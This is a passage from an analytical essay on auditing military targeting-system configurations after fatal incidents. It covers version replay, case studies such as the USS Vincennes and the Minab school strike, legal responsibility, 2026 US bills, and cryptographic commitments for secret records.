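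### Replaying the event under two versions

Before they replay the shot, engineers should test the rebuilt system on ordinary traffic from the hour before it. If the gun logged 40 objects in that hour and the rebuilt system reproduces all 40 scores and outcomes, they have good reason to trust it. Then they replay the shot under version 41 and again under version 40, which had, say, a threshold of 0.95.

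| Version in force | Previous version | What investigators can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the aircraft | Holds fire | Without the change, the aircraft would not have appeared on the screen |
| Offers the aircraft | Offers the aircraft | The change didn't matter. An older rule, the classifier or the sensor may explain the prompt |
| Holds fire | Either result | The replay has failed to reproduce the event. The data are incomplete, the rebuild is wrong or somebody changed the gun outside the log |

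Given a score of 0.93, version 41 offers the aircraft and version 40 holds fire. The relevant change is therefore the one that produced version 41, which everyone approved, not the recent edit that first looked suspicious. If several small changes led to version 41, the engineers should also replay the shot under the last version the legal adviser examined in full.

Keeley distinguishes two depths of audit. A high-level audit shows which inputs influenced a decision, and so which did not. His example is a reviewer asking why a system didn't see children playing next to a building before destroying it. Software can draw a diagram of the inputs directly from the policy. A detailed audit shows how much weight each input had, how old it was and how much trust the system assigned to it. For the battery, the high-level audit would show whether the list of friendly aircraft influenced the decision,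 and the detailed audit would compare the score with the threshold.

Keeley estimates that reviewing a critical decision should take less than 30 minutes if experts wrote the policy in an interactive graphical language. He is president of the company that sells such a language, and he cites the company's material for the figure. The method works only on policies made of explicit numbers and relationships, so, like change-impact analysis, it can't explain a classifier's score.

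The final statement should separate findings from doubts. For this shot it might read: "Gun 2 fired at 14:01:45 UTC, give or take two seconds, while running version 41. In replay, version 41 offers the aircraft as a target with the logged score of 0.93, and version 40 holds fire. We can't establish why the operator confirmed after four seconds."

### When exact replay fails

If the gun kept the aircraft's track and score but not the images, engineers can still feed the score into both sets of rules to test whether a rule change mattered. They can't run the images through an older classifier, so they can't tell whether retraining mattered. Sometimes they don't need the score either. Version 41 holds fire on everything in the medical corridor, whatever its score, so a prompt for a helicopter there could not have come from version 41 working as designed. Recordings from neighbouring radars or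 from the aircraft itself may fill other gaps.

Replays of the same incident can give different output because of random numbers or parallel processing. If the gun logged the random numbers and the order of calculation, engineers can make the replay exact. Otherwise they have to repeat it many times. Suppose the newer version offers an aircraft as a target in 600 of 1,000 runs and the older version in 50. Even if all 50 were among the 600, the older version would not have offered it in the other 550. If the runs fairly represent the conditions at the time, there is at least about a 92 per cent chance that the prompt would not have appeared without the change. This is weaker evidence than an exact replay, but an inquiry can use it.

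A classifier that keeps learning in use, adjusting itself after every object, may exist in a given form for only a few seconds. If the gun saves the model every hour and logs everything the model learned from, engineers can start from the last saved copy and repeat the learning up to the shot. Hourly copies of a 500-megabyte model take up about 4.4 terabytes a year. If that log is lost, engineers can test the copies saved just before and just after the shot. If both offer the aircraft as a target, the model in between probably did too, though they can't prove it. If the copies disagree, they can say only that the system could have produced the prompt. A force that needs firmer answers can turn learning off in the field and load new models as numbered versions.

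### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed a plane was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. But the airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, and the crew had misread data from the ship's Aegis air-defence system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

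Investigators could establish this because the ship recorded its own data. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* explains that the radar, the command-and-decision computer and the weapons control computer recorded the signals they received and processed on magnetic tape. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a constant identification code, and data from a second warship, USS Sides, support the tapes.

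The tapes also contradicted the government's first account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the plane was diving outside its normal corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour and an altitude of 7,000 to 9,000 feet. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that it was climbing inside the corridor, at 400 to 475 miles an hour and an altitude of 10,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Crowe endorsed the inquiry's report on 18 August, as the published file of Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows. Without the tapes, the inquiry would have had to rely much more on the crew's memories.

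The tapes give anyone reconstructing the settings reason to focus on how the ship displayed its computers' calculations rather than on the calculations themselves. The Pentagon promised to modify the devices that display critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A change record should therefore cover screen layouts, because a different layout can lead a crew to a different decision from the same data. Signal recordings can't show which screen a sailor looked at or how he read it, so reconstructing that part of the event still depends on memory.

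### The British Tornado, 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, attributes the error partly to the Patriot's settings. Its criteria for identifying these missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

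The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio challenge that an aircraft's transponder answers, was also missing a setting. Its encrypted mode, Mode 4, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to get. A change record that listed only the files present would not have shown that the codes were missing, so it should also list anything the approved configuration requires that the weapon lacks.

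The Tornado did not answer the Patriot's query, but the evidence about its transponder is limited. The ground check before take-off was satisfactory, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. If the failure disabled every mode, loading the Mode 1 codes would have made no difference. In its summary, the Ministry of Defence says only that their absence made the accident more likely.

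The US and British accounts of the incident differ. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the contributory factors also included the wide criteria programmed into the Patriot and rules of engagement that were not robust enough. Replaying the recorded track under tighter criteria could have tested how much the settings mattered. The British summary reports no such replay and gives neither the criteria's values nor the software version, so outsiders can't run one.

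The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete a challenge-and-response IFF check after take-off. If both sides log the check, they create a dated record that the transponder was working in flight, which would make some of the missing evidence easier to get.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at Super Hornet jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile brought down a jet, whose crew ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts the start of the shooting at 23:25 UTC on 21 December, which was 22 December locally. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts it shortly before 2 a.m. In Yemen's time zone, 23:25 UTC is 02:25, so the accounts don't quite agree unless the ship kept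 a different local time. An inquiry should convert every time to UTC and record which clock it came from.

The Navy's investigation found that the crew had tagged both jets as "unknown" and wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working. Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. Sailors described stale IFF data, missing replies in one encrypted mode, and replies that the ship's computers didn't match with other sensor tracks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. An investigator could easily miss a temporary setting like this if the log contained only approved versions.

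A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem involved software faults across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only poor integration of training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, and the page does not mention the software faults.

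Once every ship has the corrected software, engineers can test the faulty version only if somebody kept it, along with the radar and IFF data from that night. None of the public accounts mentions a replay. The Navy did not recover the lost jet, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, so investigators couldn't examine its transponder. The second jet landed safely and could have served as a comparison. Many conclusions in the published report are blacked out, so outsiders can't tell how far the Navy's reconstruction went.

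### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People chose the target from a database, so the configuration to reconstruct is the target record, including its age. This account comes from news reports, which rely largely on unnamed officials. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and had not released its results by September.

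The target record had listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps for years, although the school had become visibly separate from the base. Images show the two as one compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate entrance in 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 there were painted walls and a football field. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Later reviews of the building did not lead to an update of that database either, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

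The age of the images is harder to determine. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a finding that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But a clear image from early 2019, seven years before the strike, should have shown the football field. The images may have been older than reported or unclear, or someone may have missed the school when looking at them.

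The reports also point to two different failures. In one account, the analyst's note never reached the planners. In the other, which Straight Arrow News attributes to CNN, the targeting system flagged some Iranian records as outdated, and commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency". Both could be true, since a planner could see that a record was old without knowing what had changed. An inquiry could distinguish them by retrieving the record exactly as each approver saw it, including its version, last review date, image and any warning. None of this has appeared in public. The same gap made it hard to establish what the aircrew at Kunduz had received.

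Some of the planners' software has also changed. Some staff relied on Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting platform, to catch outdated intelligence, but there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. After the strike its maker, Palantir, added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. If investigators ran the Minab record through the current Maven, it might raise a warning that planners didn't see in February. They need the software and data as they were in February, but it is unclear from the reports whether anyone kept them. CNN also reported in July that the intelligence review had been delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The delay gives routine updates more time to overwrite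 the February software and data.

### A reconstruction drill

A force can test before an incident whether its records are good enough. An exercise team stages a simulated engagement on four training guns, using recorded tracks. It secretly decides which version each gun runs, how far off the clocks are, whether an override is active and which file is missing, then seals a record of these choices. Investigators from another unit then get the guns and the logs without warning.

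Keeley expects forces to demand audits in "hours and days", not the months that airline crash inquiries can take. The limits below are proposals meant to fit that expectation.

| Time after the shot | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Stop restarts, updates and deletions at the battery, headquarters and the contractor | No evidence lost after this point |
| 4 hours | Copy and hash the data, name the version on each gun and warn units with the same version | No wrong version. "Unknown" counts as correct only where the exercise team removed the evidence |
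| 24 hours | Align the clocks and rebuild the version | Time of the shot correct to within 5 seconds, and the rebuilt hash matches |
| 72 hours | Replay the event under both versions and write the statement | Correctly says whether a change made the difference, and lists every planted gap as a doubt |

A confident wrong answer should fail the whole drill, because the same mistake in a real inquiry might send the wrong person to court or leave a dangerous version of the rules in service. In some drills the latest edit should be harmless, or investigators will learn to blame it every time. In others, the exercise team should delete the sensor images, so that the correct answer is partial.

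One successful drill proves little, because a team that guesses between two versions for each of four guns will get all four right once in 16 tries on average. If its investigators pass ten varied drills in a row, the force can say with 95 per cent confidence that they succeed at least 74 per cent of the time, by the same calculation as for the planted edits.

After the exercise, the team should find out what delayed the investigators. If they spent a day aligning clocks to learn which version of the rules a gun was running, the battery should add version stamps to its engagement log. Without the stamps, even faster investigators would have to guess the version if a battery's clock had been reset before they arrived.

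## Using the records to establish responsibility

Suppose that on 6 May, under version 42, the operator takes four seconds to confirm a helicopter in the medical corridor that scored 0.87, and the guns kill the five people on board. The helicopter belonged to a civilian hospital and carried a red cross. Nobody had prepared the one-page notice, so the change record holds only entries from the software, the technician and the battery commander. A replay shows that the system would have held fire under version 41. Investigators now know which rules were in force and that the change affected the outcome. Whether anyone is to blame is a separate question, and the legal tests differ for the people involved and for the state.

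### What a court has to establish

The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for individual guilt (Article 30). To convict someone of attacking medical transport, prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to attack medical transport. An honest mistake about what the object was therefore defeats the charge, even if the mistake was careless. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read Article 30 as excluding recklessness, which means knowingly accepting a risk. Additional Protocol I uses "wilfully" for its comparable crimes, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that to include recklessness, so the same evidence might support a conviction in one court but not in the other.

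Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes their forces commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that a military commander had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The knowledge test in Article 86 of Additional Protocol I is narrower, requiring that superiors knew or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was coming. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches.

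State responsibility does not itself require a guilty mind. It requires showing that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke an international obligation. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including acts that exceed their orders. Under Article 91 of the protocol, it must also pay compensation for violations. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack based on a reasonable mistake of fact breaks the rule against attacking civilians, so the care people took before the shot can matter here too.

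| What someone must establish | Records that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The accused caused the attack | Author field, engagement log, replay under both versions | Whether the login's owner was at the keyboard |
| The accused had intent and knowledge | Crew messages, screen recordings, stated reasons | What the person believed |
| The commander had effective control | Orders, approvals, list of units affected | Whether the units obeyed in practice |
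| The commander knew or should have known | Delivery times of notices, replay results, earlier incident reports | Whether the commander understood them |
| The commander failed to act | Time when someone withdrew the version, reports to higher authority | What else was possible at the time |
| The conduct belongs to the state | Login, loading record, contract with the supplier | Whether an enemy used a stolen login |
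| The state broke an obligation | Full configuration, legal opinion, test results | Whether the risk was reasonable in the circumstances |

### The helicopter shot, person by person

The *editor* is the technician, and the record holds his login, both edits, and a note that the editing tool swapped the rules when he saved the file. If he wanted the guns to fire on a medical flight, he could be guilty of committing the crime through the operator, because the Rome Statute covers a crime committed through another person even when that person is innocent. The record would contain the same two lines if he had never noticed the swap. Engineers can test the innocent explanation by saving version 41 in the same tool without editing it. If the rules change places, the tool does what he claims, though he may still have known that it would. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such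 as messages, a search for the helicopter timetable, or earlier saves after which he corrected the order.

The technician may still have committed a lesser offence. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice covers dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence. But the commander approved the lower threshold, so the technician's negligence would be failing to check the rest of the file, and a court would want to know whether anyone had ever told him to check it.

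The *approving commander* accepted a threshold of 0.85 under opinion 7, which required the corridor rule to come first. If his approval screen showed the whole change, he ignored a legal condition. If it showed only the threshold, the fault lies more with whoever designed the screen. Either way, he is probably not liable for this shot under Article 28, because it requires a crime by his subordinates, and an operator who honestly mistook the helicopter for a drone did not commit one.

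His position changes after the shot. Suppose he receives a replay on 7 May in which version 42 offers the operator 2 of 40 recorded corridor flights, and he leaves it loaded. With ten corridor flights a day, there is about a 97 per cent chance that the operator will be offered at least one more helicopter within a week. If the operator confirms one in ten of these prompts, the chance of another shot that week is about 30 per cent. That is well below the Rome Statute's standard for knowing a consequence, which is awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Leaving the version loaded looks much more like recklessness. The record would be strong evidence of when his mistake became a risk he chose to take.

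The *legal adviser* did not approve the swap. Opinion 7 helps her only because the record preserved its condition. A field marked "legal: approved" would have made it look as if she had cleared the whole change. If she had seen the replay with two medical helicopters in it and signed anyway, her conduct would at least be a professional failure. Complicity is harder to prove, because under the Rome Statute a person who assists a crime must do so for the purpose of facilitating it.

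The crew received no message about version 42, and the empty acknowledgement log supports the operator if she says so. The camera recording matters more for her than the change record. Investigators have to ask what she saw if the red cross was clearly visible for three of the four seconds, or whether her instructions required her to use the camera if it was pointing elsewhere.

The *state* is the easiest to hold responsible because its own technician changed the weapon, even though he exceeded his instructions. If an enemy intruder had made the edit, the edit would not be the state's act, but firing the gun still would be, and the inquiry would turn to whether the state had secured and checked its weapon. A state can also pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air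 Flight 655.

After the Kunduz hospital attack, the US investigation concluded that the crew didn't know they were firing on a hospital, and General Joseph Votel told reporters in 2016 that the attack was therefore not a war crime. Sixteen service members faced administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges. An inquiry into the helicopter would probably end in much the same way, with the records used to decide who received a reprimand.

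### Do records close the responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap" because their makers can't predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime, it might be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine.

The law professor Peter Margulies argues that commanders should be responsible for autonomous weapons under a standard he calls "dynamic diligence". They would have to continually reassess how the weapon performs, adjust how people work with it, and set limits on factors such as time and distance. Change records suit this proposal because a duty to keep checking is enforceable only if someone can later see when the checks took place. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers crimes committed by forces, and a weapon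 cannot commit a crime. Margulies is arguing for an extension of command responsibility that no international court has adopted.

The battery example shows how far records can help under existing law. The shot on 6 May can be traced to two edits, made on a particular date, that put the helicopter on the screen, and each edit has an author. Responsibility is harder to trace for a retrained classifier. If seven new objects cross the threshold after retraining, nobody chose those seven, and even the engineers may be unable to say why they crossed. But people did choose to put the new classifier on the guns, whether or not they ran a replay first, and that decision can have an author, a date and an approver.

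A list of authors doesn't establish fault, and better logging won't change that. The technician fixed a spelling mistake, the toolmaker sorted rules alphabetically because users liked it, the commander approved a reasonable number and the lawyer attached a sensible condition. All of them may have acted with reasonable care. A court or disciplinary board needs a standard to judge their conduct against, and the force has to set it beforehand. A missing replay is evidence of negligence if a rule required one. Otherwise, it only shows that the record is incomplete. If nobody fell short of the standard, the remaining remedies are compensation by the state and a corrected procedure.

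### Blame that lands on the operator

Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human, who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by leaving the operator with the blame. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

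Engagement logs could make this worse. They record the operator's button press to the millisecond, while the decisions that put the helicopter in front of her lie in other systems, under other people's control. An investigator who starts with the most detailed record will therefore examine the operator's actions first.

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, suggests that good records of design decisions are not enough to establish responsibility. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators documented the car's settings in detail. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it delayed hard braking for a second to avoid false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software drove. Prosecutors decided in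 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the test driver, whom a camera had filmed looking down, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The driver looked away, and the settings didn't excuse that. But the case shows that prosecutors can charge only the operator even when a full account of the configuration exists. A force can reduce this risk by requiring any finding against an operator to state the last change that affected what she saw, who approved it and whether anyone told her.

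### People who would rather not know

A delivery record for a notice is evidence that the recipient knew what it said, and commanders' lawyers will recognize this. An officer could ask staff to hold back the notices, or have a deputy receive them, and later deny knowing about version 42 of the rules.

How well the records can establish responsibility depends on the law that applies. In the Čelebići case in 2001, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a superior who has alarming information in his possession can be liable even if he never read it. An unopened notice in a commander's inbox could therefore be enough. But the chamber also held that a superior is not liable merely for failing to seek information out, which would favour an officer who arranged not to receive such notices. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is stricter. In 2009, the pre-trial judges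 in the Bemba case read it as requiring commanders to take steps to find out what their troops were doing.

Automatic notices help here too, because staff can't quietly agree to withhold them. The log should record any request to redirect or switch off the notices, and who made it, as it would a change to a threshold. An officer has good reason to have someone else read the notices while he sleeps, but an arrangement that lasts six months is much harder to justify.

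A headquarters could send every commander 200 notices a week and then claim that they all knew what every notice said. A tribunal should ask whether a reasonable officer could have found the relevant warning among the rest, so the record needs to include both that warning and the number of notices that arrived that week.

### How an inquiry should handle the records

In 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy published non-binding guidelines on investigating violations of the law of war. They advise forces to record their operations where feasible, secure evidence at the scene, report incidents up the chain of command and assess each one. A reasonable suspicion of a war crime should lead to a criminal investigation that is independent, impartial, thorough and prompt, while an administrative inquiry can deal with other violations. In the helicopter case, an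 initial view that it was "a software problem" could lead to an administrative inquiry before anyone has asked about the technician's intent.

US Department of Defense Directive 2311.01, reissued in 2020, requires personnel to report incidents that may involve a violation of the law of war. The duty applies once there is credible information, meaning information that a reasonable commander would think accurate enough to justify a further look, even if no violation has been proved. A replay showing that an unrequested edit put a medical helicopter on the screen would seem to meet this test once people have died. The same replay might not meet it before a shot is fired, since the prompt would have harmed no one.

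Inquiries have to show that a record is authentic and who has held it. A hash that investigators compute on 7 May can show only that the file hasn't changed since then, so the log's earlier checkpoints have to cover the time before. The *chain of custody* should list the person, time, purpose and hash for each handover. Since 2017 the US Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to certify that a copy matches the original by comparing hashes, usually without testifying in court. This makes the battery's log easier to admit as evidence, but the other side can still argue that the original log was false.

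Armed forces also separate safety inquiries from disciplinary ones. A US Air Force safety board tries to prevent the next accident, and it can promise witnesses that the service won't use their statements to punish them. A separate accident board establishes the facts for legal or disciplinary purposes, using the physical evidence and data but not the confidential statements. For the battery, both boards should get the change records, engagement logs and replays. If the technician tells the safety board that everyone knew the tool shuffled the rules, the board can warn other units that day, but the accident board has to find its own evidence for the same fact.

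Without this separation, he has good reason to say nothing, and if he does, other units would keep using the tool. The drawback is that an officer might escape discipline for something a colleague has already described to the safety board. That is easier to defend for an unintended swap than for a suspected war crime, and a safety board that finds evidence of deliberate killing should stop and call criminal investigators.

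### The 2026 bills in Congress

In June 2026, two US senators proposed a law that would require some of these records. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, would require autonomous weapons and military AI, "to the maximum extent practicable", to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions that are good enough for a review after an engagement. "Decision logic" might cover the rules in force at the moment of the shot. It doesn't obviously cover who changed them, when and on whose authority, so a force could comply by keeping a good engagement log without any record of rule changes.

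Kelly's bill also requires retesting after any significant software update, but only when certifying weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The battery would fall outside that requirement. Training would have to continue as software changes. The bill would set up a central repository for incidents and near misses, including cases in which a system selected targets contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. The first medical helicopter the battery presented as a target would belong there, even if the operator rejected it.

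The repository would copy aviation safety reporting as far as possible. In the American system that NASA has run since 1976, pilots report their own errors, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them unless they involve an accident or a crime. A technician could therefore report the sorting tool without fear of punishment if he did so before 6 May.

Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate four days after Kelly's bill. Schiff's bill covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets, so it would apply to the battery. The Secretary of Defense would have to identify a "designated commander" as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed, and the records would have to include the commander's name.

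The weak point is the definition of the designated commander as the *highest-ranking* commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. For the battery, this could be a general who oversees dozens of units and has never heard of version 42. Naming the general on the record also isn't enough under Article 28, since prosecutors would still have to prove what the general knew or should have known. The record would be more useful if it also named the officer who approved the configuration.

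Other parts of Schiff's bill are closer to change control. A weapon could not expand its authorised targets or area without explicit human approval, and a designated commander would have to review any material expansion of the target set before the weapon used force against it. Changes made after the first operational tests would need appropriate testing. Senior officials would check for "secure logging to enable traceability" before a weapon was fielded, but semi-autonomous weapons like the battery would again be exempt from that review. The incident repository would go to the Pentagon's operational test office. According to Liang, the administration had cut that office's proposed budget by two-thirds.

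The Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of these ideas in its annual defence policy bill, which it reported to the full chamber on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784*. Liang traces most of the text to a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and substantial parts to Kelly's. The Senate bill would require records of target selection data and logic, and set up a repository that also covers near misses. The House version would require less. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write in *The NDAA* that it gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. They also suggest that Congress should be told when a waiver of Directive 3000.09 outlasts its expected period, which is the same problem as an override that nobody lifts.

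Neither version had become law by late November. A motion to begin debate in the Senate failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, with Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran and the size of the budget (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House passed its bill on 22 July, by 219 votes to 206 according to MeriTalk, or 216 to 212 according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

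Staff from both chambers have been negotiating a joint text since September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, predicted no vote before December and said the bill would probably still pass, though Democrats won both chambers in November and have less reason to settle before they take over. Talks were continuing on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026). Public accounts concentrate on money and Iran, and don't indicate whether the record-keeping clauses will survive.

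### Records that a state won't show

An inquiry may never see the best evidence because the state that holds it has classified it. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its first contentious case, a dispute between Albania and Britain over an incident in 1946 in which British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel. The court asked Britain for the orders given to its ships, and Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. In its 1949 judgment, the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves supported.

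Domestic courts have more ways to handle secret records. A judge can read a secret file in private, and US law allows the government to give a defendant an approved summary instead of a classified document. Both methods depend on trusting the state to have handed over the genuine file, though a *commitment* reduces the need for that trust.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope with a date on it. Before version 42 takes effect, the force generates a random number r of 32 bytes and computes

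C = H(r, m)

where m is the full change record and H is a hash function. It gives C to an outsider, such as an ally or a court registry, and keeps r and m secret. If an inquiry begins two years later, the force hands the judge r and m, and the judge recomputes the hash. A match shows that the force had exactly this record on the day it handed over C, because nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same hash.

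The random number r prevents guessing. If the enemy knows the format of the battery's file and lacks only the threshold, which runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the order of three rules, there are 101 × 6 = 606 possible files. A laptop could hash them all almost instantly and find the one that matches. With r mixed in, the enemy would also have to guess r from 2^256 possible numbers.

A dishonest state can claim to have lost the number r, without which nobody can open the envelope. To prevent this, the force can split r among, say, five custodians so that any three can rebuild it. A state could also commit to versions 41 and 42 on the same day and later open whichever suits it. The record inside each envelope should therefore list the guns and the start time, and every engagement log entry should identify its envelope.

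### A glass box on the console

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed using hashes to check compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, because adding one could be as simple as changing a setting. Their method would instead check after an attack whether a person ordered it.

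The state would record what the operator saw, a video of her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes identifying her and her commander. A "glass box" on the console, whose design everyone could inspect, would hash the few seconds of data up to and including the command to fire, and store the hash with a time stamp. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes periodically, while the state kept the recordings. A glass box on the weapon would detect the shot and receive the console's hash. If the console's time stamp came later than the shot, that command could not have caused the shot. After a suspicious attack, the organisation could ask the state for the recording and compare it with the hash.

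Gubrud and Altmann don't mention a random number, but they hardly need one, because a few seconds of video contain far too much detail to guess. They seem too confident that a stolen database would yield only gibberish. It would also contain the time of every engagement, from which an enemy could learn how often each console fired and when it stopped.

Their scheme would not flag the helicopter shot, because a human selected the target, the time stamps were in order and the recording would match its hash. To detect version 42, the glass box would also have to store a hash of the configuration, and the organisation would need a commitment to each approved version. This would be a modest addition to the design but a larger political step, because states would be accepting scrutiny of their rules as well as of their operators.

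### Proving that a secret rule was applied

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. "Accountable Algorithms", a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, proposes that public bodies use such proofs to show that they decide cases by a rule fixed in advance. A tax authority, for example, would publish a cryptographic commitment to its secret formula for choosing whom to audit, which would fix the formula without revealing it. For each taxpayer, it would then publish a proof that the decision followed from the committed formula and that taxpayer's data. The taxpayer could check that nobody had invented a special rule for her, without learning how to avoid an audit.

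For the battery, a proof might show that the prompt on 6 May followed from applying the rules committed on 4 May to a committed score, without revealing the threshold. The proof would succeed because the battery applied version 42 exactly as written, but it would offer little reassurance when the problem is the rule itself.

The force should also prove claims about the content, such as "no object in the medical corridor can lead to a prompt". It could produce that proof for version 41 but not for version 42, and a foreign hospital could check it without learning any thresholds. This is realistic for a short rule file. Covering the classifier would take far more computing, so the proof would probably start from the classifier's score, as change-impact analysis does.

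Neither a commitment nor a proof shows that the records are complete. A state can commit to 300 change records and leave out the 301st, or fire from a weapon that it never registered. Numbering the entries exposes a gap in the middle of a list but not a second, undisclosed list, so inquiries need physical evidence to compare with the log. If the battery received 5,000 rounds and has 3,800 left, and the log accounts for 1,000, then 200 rounds are missing from the log or from the store. Inquiries can also check the log against wreckage, radar tracks from neighbouring countries and survivors' accounts, which the state doesn't control.

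### How reporters pieced together Israel's orders

Journalists have had to reconstruct a change to secret rules without any of these tools. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported on orders that Israel's military leadership issued after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. An order at 1 p.m. that day allowed mid-ranking officers to strike a much wider range of targets in Gaza and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts, strikes that endangered so many had needed approval from far more senior commanders, and the usual limit was much lower. An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the leadership lifted that limit two days later. The Israeli military told the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but its forces had continued to follow the law.

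The limit was the threshold above which a strike needed a more senior officer's approval. Changing it changed how many people had to agree to a strike, and at what rank. It did not in itself settle whether any strike was lawful, because the law requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage expected from that particular attack.

To establish those few numbers and dates, the reporters reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped vet, approve or carry out strikes. Even so, a family that lost relatives on 9 October can't tell from the published account which officer approved the strike, what number he entered or whether the daily total had already passed 500. If Israel had deposited a commitment to each order at the time of issue, a court could now confirm the text and hour of any order the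 state or a leaker produced. The court would still depend on witnesses to learn of an order that nobody had deposited.
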